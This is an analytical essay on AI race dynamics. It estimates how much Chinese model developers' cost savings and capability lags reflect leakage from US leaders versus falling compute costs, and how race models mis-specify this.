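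Google researchers described mixture of experts in published papers years before DeepSeek used it. DeepSeek divided the model into smaller experts and found a better way to share the work evenly among them. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, also credits multi-head latent attention (MLA) and training with lower-precision numbers. These mainly save memory and make each operation cheaper, so they help explain V3's low cost but not the gap in the number of operations between R1 and o1. We don't know whether GPT-4o uses a similar mixture-of-experts design, so it isn't clear how much of an advantage the design gave DeepSeek over OpenAI.

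The leader may have been inefficient. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, five months before V3. At 3× a year, the trend explains a factor of 1.6 of the gap and leaves a residual of 7, as large as the one for o1. Leakage from Meta is unlikely to explain this residual, because a developer that copied Llama's recipe would have got roughly Llama's efficiency. Epoch AI suspects that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were also inefficient for their size. If we choose one of these models as the leader, almost any competent follower will appear to have had help.

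R1 may also not have fully matched o1. DeepSeek published these scores, using OpenAI's official results for o1 because o1 was difficult to access from mainland China.

| Test | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3% | 39.2% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 49.9% | 59.1% | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| Fixing software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 38.8% | 42.0% | 48.9% | 49.2% |
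| Editing code in several languages (Aider-Polyglot) | 16.0% | 49.6% | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| Factual recall (SimpleQA) | 38.2% | 24.9% | 47.0% | 30.1% |

R1 matches o1 in mathematics and in fixing software bugs, but it is well behind on factual recall, as V3 is behind GPT-4o. If R1's overall shortfall is equivalent to a factor of 2 in compute, as Amodei judged V3's to be, the residual falls from 5 to 2.5.

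The estimate for o1 could easily be wrong by a similar factor, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much compute it used for either o1 or GPT-4o. If the true figure was 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, correcting for both problems leaves a residual of about 1.2, without assuming any leakage or special skill on DeepSeek's part. If it was 8 × 10<sup>25</sup>, the residual is back at 5 even after allowing for R1's weaknesses.

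Even if we knew all these numbers exactly, the residual would be small compared with the 41-fold spread that Mertens and colleagues found among models from the same developer. With that spread, the compute needed by two models picked at random from one company would differ by more than a factor of 5 about 43% of the time, and by more than a factor of 7 about a third of the time. Since gaps this large occur within a single company, a fivefold gap between two companies isn't enough to show that one copied the other.

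The same spread implies a 95% range for R1's imitation advantage of about 0.1 to nearly 300, which is consistent with either a large benefit from leakage or none. Leading reasoning models may vary less, but the range would have to be far narrower before we could infer anything about leakage from this pair.

### What later releases have added

Since January 2025, the evidence about followers' costs has improved more than the evidence about leaders' costs. The first version of DeepSeek's R1 paper gave no training cost, as CTV News points out, and the $294,000 figure appeared only in September 2025. That figure no longer looks like an outlier. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) includes a table of published costs, which lists the reinforcement learning for MiniMax-M1, another Chinese model, at 258,048 H800 GPU hours, or $530,000.

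V3's chip hours look less exceptional too. According to the same table, OpenAI trained gpt-oss, an open model released in August 2025, in 2.1 million H100 hours, fewer than V3 took. OpenAI may have used its own stronger models as teachers for gpt-oss, so it isn't a clean example of an isolated entrant. But at least one leader could train a model in a similar number of hours within a year of V3's release.

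We still have little more than guesses about what it cost to train the frontier models that followers are trying to match. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that training its foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million. Anthropic has never given an exact figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

We can't do the same calculation for Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, because Moonshot doesn't seem to have published a training cost. Taboga notes that the release also made no claim about training efficiency like DeepSeek's. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, about four times as many as R1, and ranked third on a broad index of capabilities, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. We can use its size and ranking to decide roughly which models to compare it with, but not to work out what any of these models cost to train.

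Prices don't help either, because they are a poor guide to training costs. R1 cost users $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for o1-preview. K3 costs $15, compared with $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but running the whole index on K3 is only 29% cheaper because its outputs are long.

The evidence for K3 is therefore nearly the reverse of the evidence for R1. We have the US government's accusation against Moonshot, but no known saving to divide between leakage and the trend. To calculate the saving, we would need the number of weights K3 uses per token, the number of tokens Moonshot trained it on, and the compute it spent on reinforcement learning. Anyone with the weights can work out the first, but only Moonshot can supply the other two. We would also need the same figures from Anthropic or OpenAI.

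## What would the gap be if the leader slowed down or closed off access?

Until Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, American policymakers took comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Any such estimate measures the lag while the leader runs at full speed and the follower can learn from it. We can infer little from it about how large the gap would be if either condition changed.

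Suppose two followers are each six months behind the leader. One copies everything the leader does after a six-month delay, while the other copies nothing and works at the leader's pace. Their measured lags are identical as long as the leader keeps going and access stays open. If the leader stops, the copier reaches the leader's level after six months and gets stuck there, while the independent follower overtakes the leader. If the leader carries on but closes off access, the copier stops at once and the independent follower continues as before.

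### Looking back and looking forward

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), distinguishes two gaps. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader had the follower's current capabilities. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier. We can measure the first, but the second is a forecast that depends on the follower's future chips, staff and access.

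Both gaps are usually measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year on this index since September 2024. If the leader and the follower both climb steadily at that pace, the two gaps are equal. They differ when the leader has just made a jump, or when the follower's pace is about to change.

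The forward-looking and backward-looking gaps seem to have diverged in early 2026. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts the best open models four months and 8 points behind. A follower that gains 14 points a year needs about seven months to gain 8 points. The forward-looking gap was therefore nearly twice the backward-looking one, even if no follower lost any access.

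For Kimi K3, scaling01 estimated an ECI of 155.5 and a backward-looking gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months. The forward-looking estimate used Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but did not release generally. Moonshot would match that model 8.6 months after the announcement at its own rate of progress, or 11 months after it on the trend for the best Chinese models.

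Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. A reader's reply to Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, gives its ECI as 162, slightly above the 161 that scaling01 had estimated for Mythos Preview. On these scores, K3.1 Pro matched Mythos Preview after six and a half months, two months ahead of the forecast. But ECI scores shift as new results come in. Fable 5 scored 160 in July and 163 in a later comparison. If Mythos Preview's score also rose by three points, K3.1 Pro still fell short of it.

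### The latest measured lags

Measured lags also depend on the test. The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) covers only offensive computer security, where open models trailed by 6–10 months through most of 2025 and by 4–7 months in July 2026. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports a lag of 93 days on the Progress Index.

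| Follower | Measure | Backward-looking gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models, 2023–2025 | ECI | 7 months on average (4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| Best open models, January–May 2026 | ECI | 4 months on average | Edwards and Emberson |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI's test suite | 8 months | CAISI |
| Best open models, July 2026 | Offensive security tasks | 4 to 7 months | UK AISI |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | ECI, estimated | 4.4 to 5.3 months | scaling01 |
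| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | ECI | 6 months | Reply to Abu Baker |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Progress Index | 93 days | EconoTimes |

For a general comparison, a lag of four to eight months seems about right. The Artificial Analysis index gives a much shorter one, but agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of its weight, and scaling01 considers these a better guide to everyday usefulness than to general capability. The index can also give quite different impressions of the gap. In October, K3.1 Pro scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on it, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). By early December, K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes.

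Moonshot says it deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Security tests of the released model may therefore make the company look further behind than it was.

None of these lags explains why followers are as close as they are. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, gives approximate ECI gaps between the best American and Chinese models in the web companion to its October 2026 report, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. The gap was about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. SCSP thinks distillation is a serious problem, but it warns that benchmark data alone can't separate domestic progress from gains due to distillation. The smallest gap on its chart came with DeepSeek-R1, and how much R1 benefited from OpenAI's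 outputs is still disputed.

The speed of the catch-up doesn't settle the question either. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones since about August to October 2025. scaling01 tried to use this to date the start of large-scale distillation, but considers the method weak and lists other explanations. Catching up may be easier than leading, the index may reward skills that are easy to practise, and the comparison selected the two fastest-growing Chinese developers.

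### Homegrown and US-derived progress

The people who most need an answer are those who want American companies to slow down for the sake of safety. For them, the usual lag is the wrong number, according to tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*. They want to know what the gap would look like if American companies slowed down without any deal with China, and they start by splitting Chinese capability into two parts:

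- The homegrown part comes from China's own computing power, talent and data.
- The US-derived part comes from smuggled chips, distillation, reinforcement learning tasks bought from suppliers, espionage, staff returning from abroad, and the help that American models give to Chinese researchers.

They focus particularly on distillation because it plausibly matters a lot and they think it is relatively fixable. The US-derived part includes more than leakage. It also includes smuggled chips, which the follower would lose if controls worked, even though they carry no knowledge from the leader.

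To see why the split matters, suppose the follower is 7 points behind and both developers gain 14 points a year, so the leader was at the follower's current level six months ago and the follower will reach the leader's current level in six months. The follower then either keeps everything it gets from the US or loses all of it and has only its own progress.

| What the leader does | Follower keeps gaining 14 points a year | Homegrown progress is 9 points a year | Homegrown progress is 5 points a year |
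|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps gaining 14 points a year | Stays 7 points behind | 12 points behind after a year | 16 points behind after a year |
| Slows to 7 points a year | Catches up in 1 year | Catches up in 3.5 years | 9 points behind after a year |
| Stops | Catches up in 6 months | Catches up in 9 months | Catches up in 17 months |

During a one-month pause, even the fastest follower in the table gains only 1.2 points, so Abu Baker's claim that American companies could slow down for about a month without losing the lead holds in every column. But the split matters if the leader wants to run at half speed for years, because the follower could then catch up in one year, in three and a half years, or never, depending on how much of its progress it keeps.

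The real effects would be messier. If the leader slows down but leaves access open, the follower probably can't keep gaining 14 points a year, because it has less to learn as it gets closer. If the leader closes off access, the follower keeps the data, methods and chips it already has, so it wouldn't immediately slow to its homegrown pace. It would probably also spend more on its own research, as East Germany would have done without its spies. We also can't cleanly add the two parts, because Chinese researchers run homegrown experiments on American chips.

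*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts less weight on the lag than on computing power, where the US has about nine times as much as China. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. On that view, an American company could let its lead shrink, match the Chinese company's pace with under a third of its compute, and spend the rest on safety and security. Parrack doesn't rely on the lead of a few months, calling it "functionally illusory" if China can distil or steal most of it overnight. The argument therefore depends on the US keeping its advantage in chips, but a slower pace would also give companies time to improve their security.

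### What happened when access changed

Leaders have already restricted access in several ways. These changes are natural experiments of a sort, though none is clean.

The best example is Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff could use it from 24 February 2026, but rivals couldn't buy its outputs. This lasted until about 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5, which scaling01 thinks is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview.

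OpenAI came close to matching Mythos Preview when it released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. In May, Epoch AI gave GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 159, against an estimated 161 for Mythos Preview, and the margins of error overlap. That is far too little time to learn much from a rival's announcement and train a model, so the release is fairly good evidence that a company with similar resources can reach the same level without the leader's outputs. It is weaker evidence about companies with far fewer chips, such as MiniMax and Z.ai, which together spent less than a tenth of what Anthropic spent on compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

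Chinese developers took longer. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro came six and a half months after the announcement, and it is unclear whether it matched Mythos Preview overall. In offensive security it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a June 2026 model, though neither completed the hardest of the UK institute's tests. But by October Moonshot had had access to Fable 5 for four months, and the US government accuses it of building K3 from that model, so we can't treat K3.1 Pro as the work of an isolated entrant.

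Withholding the leader's best model also distorts the usual comparison of public releases, because followers look closer to the frontier just as they lose access to it. In April, the forum post *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* put the gap at under two months excluding Mythos, while a comment based on when the models were actually finished put it at about six months. Someone who looked only at public releases might conclude that access had never mattered.

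Leaders have also hidden their models' reasoning. OpenAI did so with o1 from the start. Google later stopped showing users Gemini's reasoning, probably for fear of distillation, according to Lambert's essay for Interconnects. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) describes this step-by-step reasoning as the main target of distillation. If followers depended on copying it, hiding it should have slowed them down.

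But DeepSeek matched o1's mathematics scores four months after OpenAI announced it, without seeing its reasoning. Catch-up did not obviously slow after Google's change either. The average lag of open models on the ECI rose from three months in Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate to four in 2026, while the lag in offensive security shortened. This is weak evidence, because followers could still collect final answers, and several open models show their reasoning in full.

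We have learned the least from account closures, because followers kept getting new accounts. SCSP counts about 49,000 fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's disclosures of February and June 2026, almost 25,000 of which Anthropic linked to Alibaba. Alibaba's alleged campaign began in late April, two months after the first disclosure. Much of this traffic goes through intermediaries called transfer stations, which hide the customer's identity. Since the followers never really lost access, their later progress doesn't show what they could have done without it.

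SCSP also reports that MiniMax switched almost half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of release. MiniMax evidently wanted the newest outputs, but we can't infer from this how far it would have fallen behind with older ones.

### Two cuts at once

The biggest change, and the hardest to interpret, is a US rule on remote access to AI chips. Since 19 November 2026, it has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese developers had been using such centres abroad to get around the ban on importing the chips. The Business Times cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

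It is much too early to see an effect, because developers trained the current models before the rule existed. When an effect appears, it will be hard to attribute. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, and lists both export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the causes.

Suppose the lag does grow from six months to nine. The table gives three invented explanations that all fit.

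| Explanation | Lag if only chips were cut | Lag if only distillation were cut | Lag with both cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips matter most | 8.5 months | 6.5 months | 9 months |
| Distillation matters most | 6.5 months | 8.5 months | 9 months |
| Each can replace the other | 6.5 months | 6.5 months | 9 months |

We would observe only the starting point and the last column, which are the same in every row. The third explanation is quite plausible, because a follower that is short of chips can buy more outputs from a leader, and one that is short of outputs can generate more data on its own chips. Either restriction alone would then do little, but anyone who credited it with the whole three months would think it was decisive.

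The two were already entangled before November. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes that US officials say DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia chips, and that the White House also accuses the company of distillation. CNAS (2026), another American think tank, treats smuggling, remote access to foreign chips, espionage and distillation as different ways of making up for the same shortage of computing power.

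Comparing developers might help separate the effects of the November rule from those of the crackdown on distillation. The crackdown would affect both a company that trains in China on chips it already owns and one that rents chips abroad, but the November rule would affect only the company that rents. If that company fell further behind, it would suggest that chips matter. But there are only about half a dozen such developers, and they differ in many other ways.

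### Would followers fall far behind?

In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that acting now against both chip smuggling and distillation could "lock in a 12-24 month lead", two to four times the current gap. Anthropic has a commercial interest in both policies, and its forecast doesn't separate the effect of ending distillation from that of stopping chip smuggling.

Cheung goes further and calls distillation essential to the rise of Chinese models, based on Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026. Those papers are good evidence that Chinese researchers distil and of how they do it, but much weaker evidence that the researchers would have no substitute for distillation.

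On the other side, Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) accepts that distillation is an important problem but argues that Chinese developers have fundamental capability of their own. Like Lambert, Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, credits the big gains to reinforcement learning, not distilled data. Beren works at Zyphra, which also distils, and suspects that Chinese companies distil because hiring experts is slow, expensive and annoying. China has plenty of experts who could write the data if necessary.

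*Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) disputes the White House's claim that distilled models always fall short of the originals, citing the performance of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 on security tasks. A model beating its supposed teacher, as Phi-4 also did, suggests that its developer added something of its own.

Kimi K3.1 Pro fits this view quite well. Moonshot says it uses the same base as K3 and differs mainly in having had much more reinforcement learning. SCSP gives K3 an ECI of 158, so the new model gained about 4 points in 99 days, or about 15 points a year, which is roughly the frontier's pace. But Moonshot hasn't published enough to rule out that it used a leader's model to write the tasks or grade the answers.

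If Beren is right, losing access to outputs would make followers spend more money and perhaps delay them by a few months. Losing chips would hurt them more, because reinforcement learning takes a lot of computing power. Anthropic's forecast could then come true mainly because of the chip controls. The evidence only weakly supports this, since no major Chinese developer has yet had to train a model without access to American ones.

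## What goes wrong in race models when the whole saving is called leakage?

Predicting how followers would fare without access to a leader requires a model. A race model is a mathematical description of developers competing to build an AI system. Each developer chooses how fast to work or how much care to take, and the modeller looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no developer would change unless another did.

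A race model can represent leakage as lower costs for the follower, faster research by the follower, a smaller lead for the leader or a smaller reward for winning. It can represent falling costs as cheaper research or as growth in the computing power that a budget buys. A model needs separate numbers for leakage and falling costs if it is to be used to work out what better security would achieve, and few models have both.

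### Models without leakage or falling costs

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first AI. Each team gets a random capability *c*, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The parameter *e* measures how much the teams would mind losing to each other. If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ ÷ *e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its capability lead over the second team. With *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.6 ahead runs a 40% risk of disaster.

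In the paper's model, the race happens only once, development costs nothing, and no team learns methods from another. One finding is that more information usually makes the race more dangerous, but "information" here means knowing how capable the teams are, so the finding doesn't apply to leaked methods.

Two recent models also leave out leakage and cost. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) has two firms advance at the same constant speed until each stops for good. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets firms slow down, pause and restart. A firm's capability is the sum of its own past effort, so a follower that is a year of full-speed work behind a paused leader catches up in exactly a year, however small its budget and however good the leader's security.

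*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when two states would each choose to pause work on superintelligence. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and that the capability gap between the states is fixed. Spillovers affect only the prize. If the loser also benefits from the winner's AI, winning matters less and a pause becomes more attractive. But knowledge that reached the weaker state during the race would also narrow the gap, and in this model states are most tempted to race when they are nearly level. Leakage could therefore make a pause either more or less likely, but the model includes only the effect that makes it more likely.

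### Models with one of the two

*Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) does include imitation. Each industry has two firms. A firm that puts effort *x* into research pays β*x*² ÷ 2 and innovates at an average rate of *x*. A follower making the same effort catches up at a faster rate, *x* + *h*, where *h* is the ease of imitation. Because β is fixed, the cost of a given research effort never falls. If we chose *h* to match how often AI followers catch up, we would therefore count the effect of cheaper chips as imitation.

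Going second also has an advantage in this model even when *h* is zero. A follower needs only one innovation to catch up, however many steps behind it is, so it can skip most of the leader's work. Setting *h* to zero therefore doesn't make the follower an isolated entrant.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) treats leakage as a reduction in the entrant's costs of adapting and deploying a model, not of training it. It divides those costs by 1 + γη, where η is how openly the established developer disclosed its earlier work and γ is how much of that the entrant can reuse. No term represents a general fall in the price of computing.

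*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) makes the opposite simplification. In its model, every developer gets the same improvements in chips and algorithms, and nobody learns anything specifically from the leader. The paper compares a developer with a fixed budget to one whose budget grows exponentially. The model is useful for studying how capabilities spread, but it can't show any effect of better security because it includes no leakage to stop.

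### A model with both

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, comes closest to separating the two. The follower's progress has two parts:

follower's speed = own research + δ × capability gap

The follower's progress has two terms, its own research and diffusion from the leader. Its own research speeds up as its computing power grows. Diffusion closes a fraction δ of the gap each month (10.6% in Gan's main case), so it adds less as the follower approaches a leader that has stopped.

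Gan concludes that diffusion initially provides 81% of the follower's progress. This isn't a measurement. It follows from assuming that the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that stopped. A simplified version with constant research speed shows how. Let *u* be the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader stops. Then:

catch-up time ÷ lag = (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *u*

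For 12 months and six months, the ratio is 2, which requires *u* to be about 3.9. Diffusion's share is then 3.9 ÷ 4.9, or 80%. The share would be 94% with a four-month lag and 58% with an eight-month lag. The 12-month and six-month figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

| Model | Do costs fall over time? | Do rivals learn from the leader? | Are the two separate? |
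|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Development is free | No | Neither is included |
| Fudenberg and Koh, both models | Development is free | No | Neither is included |
| Roussel and colleagues | No | Only through the prize | No |
| Aghion and colleagues | No | Yes, through *h* | No |
| *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* | No | Yes, through γ | No |
| Fogelson and colleagues | Yes | No | Only the trend is included |
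| Gan | Computing power grows | Yes, through δ | Yes, but the split is assumed |

Most of these papers address other questions, so leaving something out doesn't necessarily make their models wrong. The problem comes when someone takes a model with a leakage term but no trend of falling costs and sets the leakage term to match the whole observed saving.

### A small model and three errors

We can see the consequences in a model with one equation:

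follower's cost = leader's cost × (1 − λ) ÷ *d*

Here λ is the leakage parameter and *d* is the factor by which costs fall for everyone. In the earlier example, the first cost is $100 million and the second, a year later, is $10 million. If *d* is 3.9, then 1 − λ = 0.10 × 3.9 = 0.39, so λ is 0.61. If we ignore the trend, *d* is 1 and λ is 0.90.

Setting λ to 0.90 overstates how much security can raise the follower's costs. Perfect security corresponds to a λ of zero. In a model without the falling-cost trend, reducing λ to zero raises the follower's cost tenfold, from $10 million to $100 million. With the trend included, the cost rises only to $25.6 million, a factor of 2.6.

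Assuming static costs also makes a delay look like a permanent barrier. Suppose the follower never has more than $10 million. If the capability always costs $100 million without leakage, perfect security permanently prevents this follower from acquiring it. But if the cost falls by a factor of 3.9 a year, it reaches $10 million after ln 10 ÷ ln 3.9 = 1.69 years, or about 20 months. With leakage, the follower would have acquired the capability after 12 months, so perfect security delays the follower by about eight months.

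A modeller who notices this problem may add falling costs but keep the old parameter of 0.90. This counts falling costs twice, because 0.90 already includes them. The predicted cost after one year is $100 million × 0.10 ÷ 3.9, or $2.6 million, about a quarter of what the follower actually paid. The model also predicts that a follower with $10 million could match the leader immediately, although it actually took a year. Security therefore appears to delay the follower by the full 20 months.

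| Version of the model | λ | Follower's cost after a year | The same with perfect security | When a $10m follower arrives | The same with perfect security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static costs | 0.90 | $10m | $100m | At once | Never |
| Falling costs, trend counted twice | 0.90 | $2.6m | $25.6m | At once | 20 months |
| Falling costs, trend counted once | 0.61 | $10m | $25.6m | 12 months | 20 months |

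The equation assumes that leaked knowledge reaches the follower immediately and that λ stays constant. Neither assumption is realistic, but all three versions make both, so they don't cause the differences between the versions.

### What security is worth

Suppose the leader earns an extra $5 million a month while nobody else has the capability. If costs are assumed to be static, perfect security seems to protect that income forever, which is worth about $600 million at a discount rate of 10% a year. Counting the trend twice gives 20 months of income, or about $100 million. The correct figure is eight months, or about $40 million. An $80 million security programme would therefore lose money, although both mistaken calculations would make it look worthwhile.

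That calculation leaves out other reasons for security, such as keeping a dangerous model away from criminals. And eight months could be worth far more than $40 million to a government that needs the time to prepare.

Real security is never perfect. Halving the leakage parameter from 0.61 to 0.305 would raise the follower's cost to $17.8 million and delay the follower by five months, more than half the delay from perfect security. If costs are assumed to be static, the leakage parameter is 0.90, and halving it would seem to raise the follower's cost to $55 million.

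Anthropic argues that America's task is largely to avoid making it easier for China to catch up. A model with static costs makes this look like a way to stay ahead permanently. Anthropic forecasts a lead of only 12 to 24 months, so its argument doesn't depend on that error, but readers who assume static costs could easily read it as a plan for a permanent lead.

War games raise the same problem, because their designers must decide how far a theft moves the thief forward, and a rule based on the raw saving would move it too far. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which players run governments and AI companies. Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events. That is evidence of what players try to do, but not of how much a real theft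 would save.

### Whether the leader invests

If followers will soon catch up anyway, a developer has less reason to pay for the next advance. In the simplest version of their model, Aghion and colleagues find that two firms that are level each choose the research effort *x* that satisfies

*x*² ÷ 2 + (*r* + *h*) × *x* = Γ ÷ β

where *r* is the interest rate and Γ is the extra profit from moving ahead. Take *r* = 0.05 and Γ ÷ β = 0.5 for illustration. If *h* is 1, effort is 0.40. If we attribute all of *h* to imitation, perfect protection raises effort to 0.95. But if half of *h* is really the common trend, protection can only reduce *h* to 0.5, and effort rises to 0.59. This is a bit too pessimistic, because cheaper computing also lowers the leader's own research costs, which the equation holds fixed.

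The error is even larger in the model from *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*. Under certain prices and with both developers fully open, the established developer keeps its customer only if its advantage from earlier experience is at least γη. If we set 1 + γη to match a tenfold saving, γη is 9. If we first divide out a 3.9-fold cost trend, γη is 1.6. The established developer would seem to need almost six times the advantage it really needs, and might wrongly decide that being open is too risky.

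### Whether the leader can slow down

Overstating leakage can make slowing down look either too dangerous or too safe, depending on what the modeller holds fixed.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, calling the whole saving leakage can make the race look more dangerous than it is. Suppose the leader in our example keeps spending $100 million and the follower keeps spending $10 million. We count a tenfold advantage in effective spending as a lead of 1, and set *e* to 1. Cheaper chips and better public methods help both developers equally, so they don't change the lead. Leakage of 0.61 multiplies the follower's effective spending by 2.56, which cuts the leader's advantage to a factor of 3.9, or a lead of 0.59. The leader then runs a 41% risk of disaster. If we call the whole saving leakage, the figure rises to 0.90, the two developers are level, the leader takes no precautions, and disaster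 is certain. Perfect security would reduce the risk to zero in either case, so its benefit also looks more than twice as large as it is.

Gan's model gives the opposite result because it holds the observed lag fixed at six months. If more of the follower's progress comes from the leader, less comes from its own research, so it slows more when the leader stops. With a diffusion share of 81%, the leader can pause for 12 months before the follower catches up. With a share of 41%, it can pause for only 7.6 months, and with no diffusion, it can pause for six. A leader that overestimated leakage might plan a year's pause and be overtaken after seven or eight months.

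Gan's approach seems better for deciding how long a leader can pause, because we can measure the lag, at least roughly, but not the capability gap without leakage. It also shows how much the value of security depends on diffusion's share. In the constant-speed version, a 10% cut in diffusion adds about 0.6 months to the catch-up time if that share is 80%, but less than 0.2 months if it is 41%.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is less worthwhile because thieves could erase much of a developer's lead even without taking the weights. If part of the apparent leakage is the common trend, a theft reduces the lead by less than the raw saving suggests, so this argument is somewhat weaker. The paper has other arguments against racing that don't depend on theft.

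### Preparing for wide diffusion

In the correct version of the small model, perfect security delays followers by the same eight months or so whether they have $1 million or $30 million. The delay is ln(1 ÷ (1 − λ)) ÷ ln *d* years, which doesn't depend on the follower's budget. (A follower with more than $39 million is an exception, because with leakage it could match the leader at once.)

| Follower's budget | Arrives if leakage continues | Arrives with perfect security | Static costs, leakage continues | Static costs, perfect security |
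|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30m | 2.3 months | 10.6 months | At once | Never |
| $10m | 12.0 months | 20.3 months | At once | Never |
| $1m | 32.3 months | 40.6 months | Never | Never |

A government that relied on the static model would conclude that small developers could never reach the capability, and that good security could stop the larger ones too. It would therefore have little reason to prepare for many people having the capability. Counting the trend twice causes the opposite mistake. It predicts that a developer with $2.6 million will reach the capability after one year instead of two, so a government might rush out poor measures or give up on security too soon.

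A follower that reaches the leader's old capability may still be less useful or less dangerous than the current leader. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of two software engineers who use AI. One wants it to get a fixed kind of short task right. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so cheap models eventually do almost as well as expensive ones. The other wants it to handle the longest tasks possible, where the most expensive models can stay ahead indefinitely. The researchers prove that the gap always closes on a measure with an upper limit. On most measures without a limit, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than log(log *C*), where *C* is training compute, which is extremely slow.

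How to prepare therefore depends on whether harm requires a fixed level of capability or an advantage over others. If a certain level is enough to help someone make a pathogen, the table above applies, and defences need to be ready before developers with small budgets reach that level. If an attacker has to beat defenders who use the newest models, a follower with last year's capability may pose much less of a threat.

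### When leakage is understated

Modellers can also underestimate leakage by just as much, for example by leaving out research costs. Suppose the $100 million and the $10 million cover only final training runs. If the leader's final run was a tenth of its development compute, as OpenAI's was in 2024, the leader spent $1 billion in total. If the follower's final run was the same share of its development compute as MiniMax's, the follower spent $44 million. The raw saving is a factor of 22.6, and dividing it by 3.9 leaves an imitation advantage of 5.8, which makes λ 0.83. With Z.ai's share, λ is 0.68. Both are higher than 0.61 because they include the saving on experiments. These figures assume that the cost of experiments falls as fast as the cost of final runs, and they leave out researchers' salaries, which certainly don't fall by a factor of 3.9 a year.

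A modeller will also underestimate λ if they don't adjust the cost trend for a short lag. A tenfold saving after four months implies a λ of 0.84, but dividing the saving by a full year's trend gives 0.61.

The trend may also partly reflect the leader's knowledge, especially if, as Pilz and colleagues suggest, better methods now spread mainly through employees who change companies. Suppose that half of the threefold yearly gain from methods, measured in logarithms, comes from the leader. The common decline is then 1.3 × √3, or about 2.25, and λ is 0.77. An isolated follower with $10 million would need 34 months instead of 20, so security that stopped every kind of leakage would delay the follower by 22 months. It would also have to stop the leader's researchers from taking what they know to other companies, which is much harder than protecting a file of weights.

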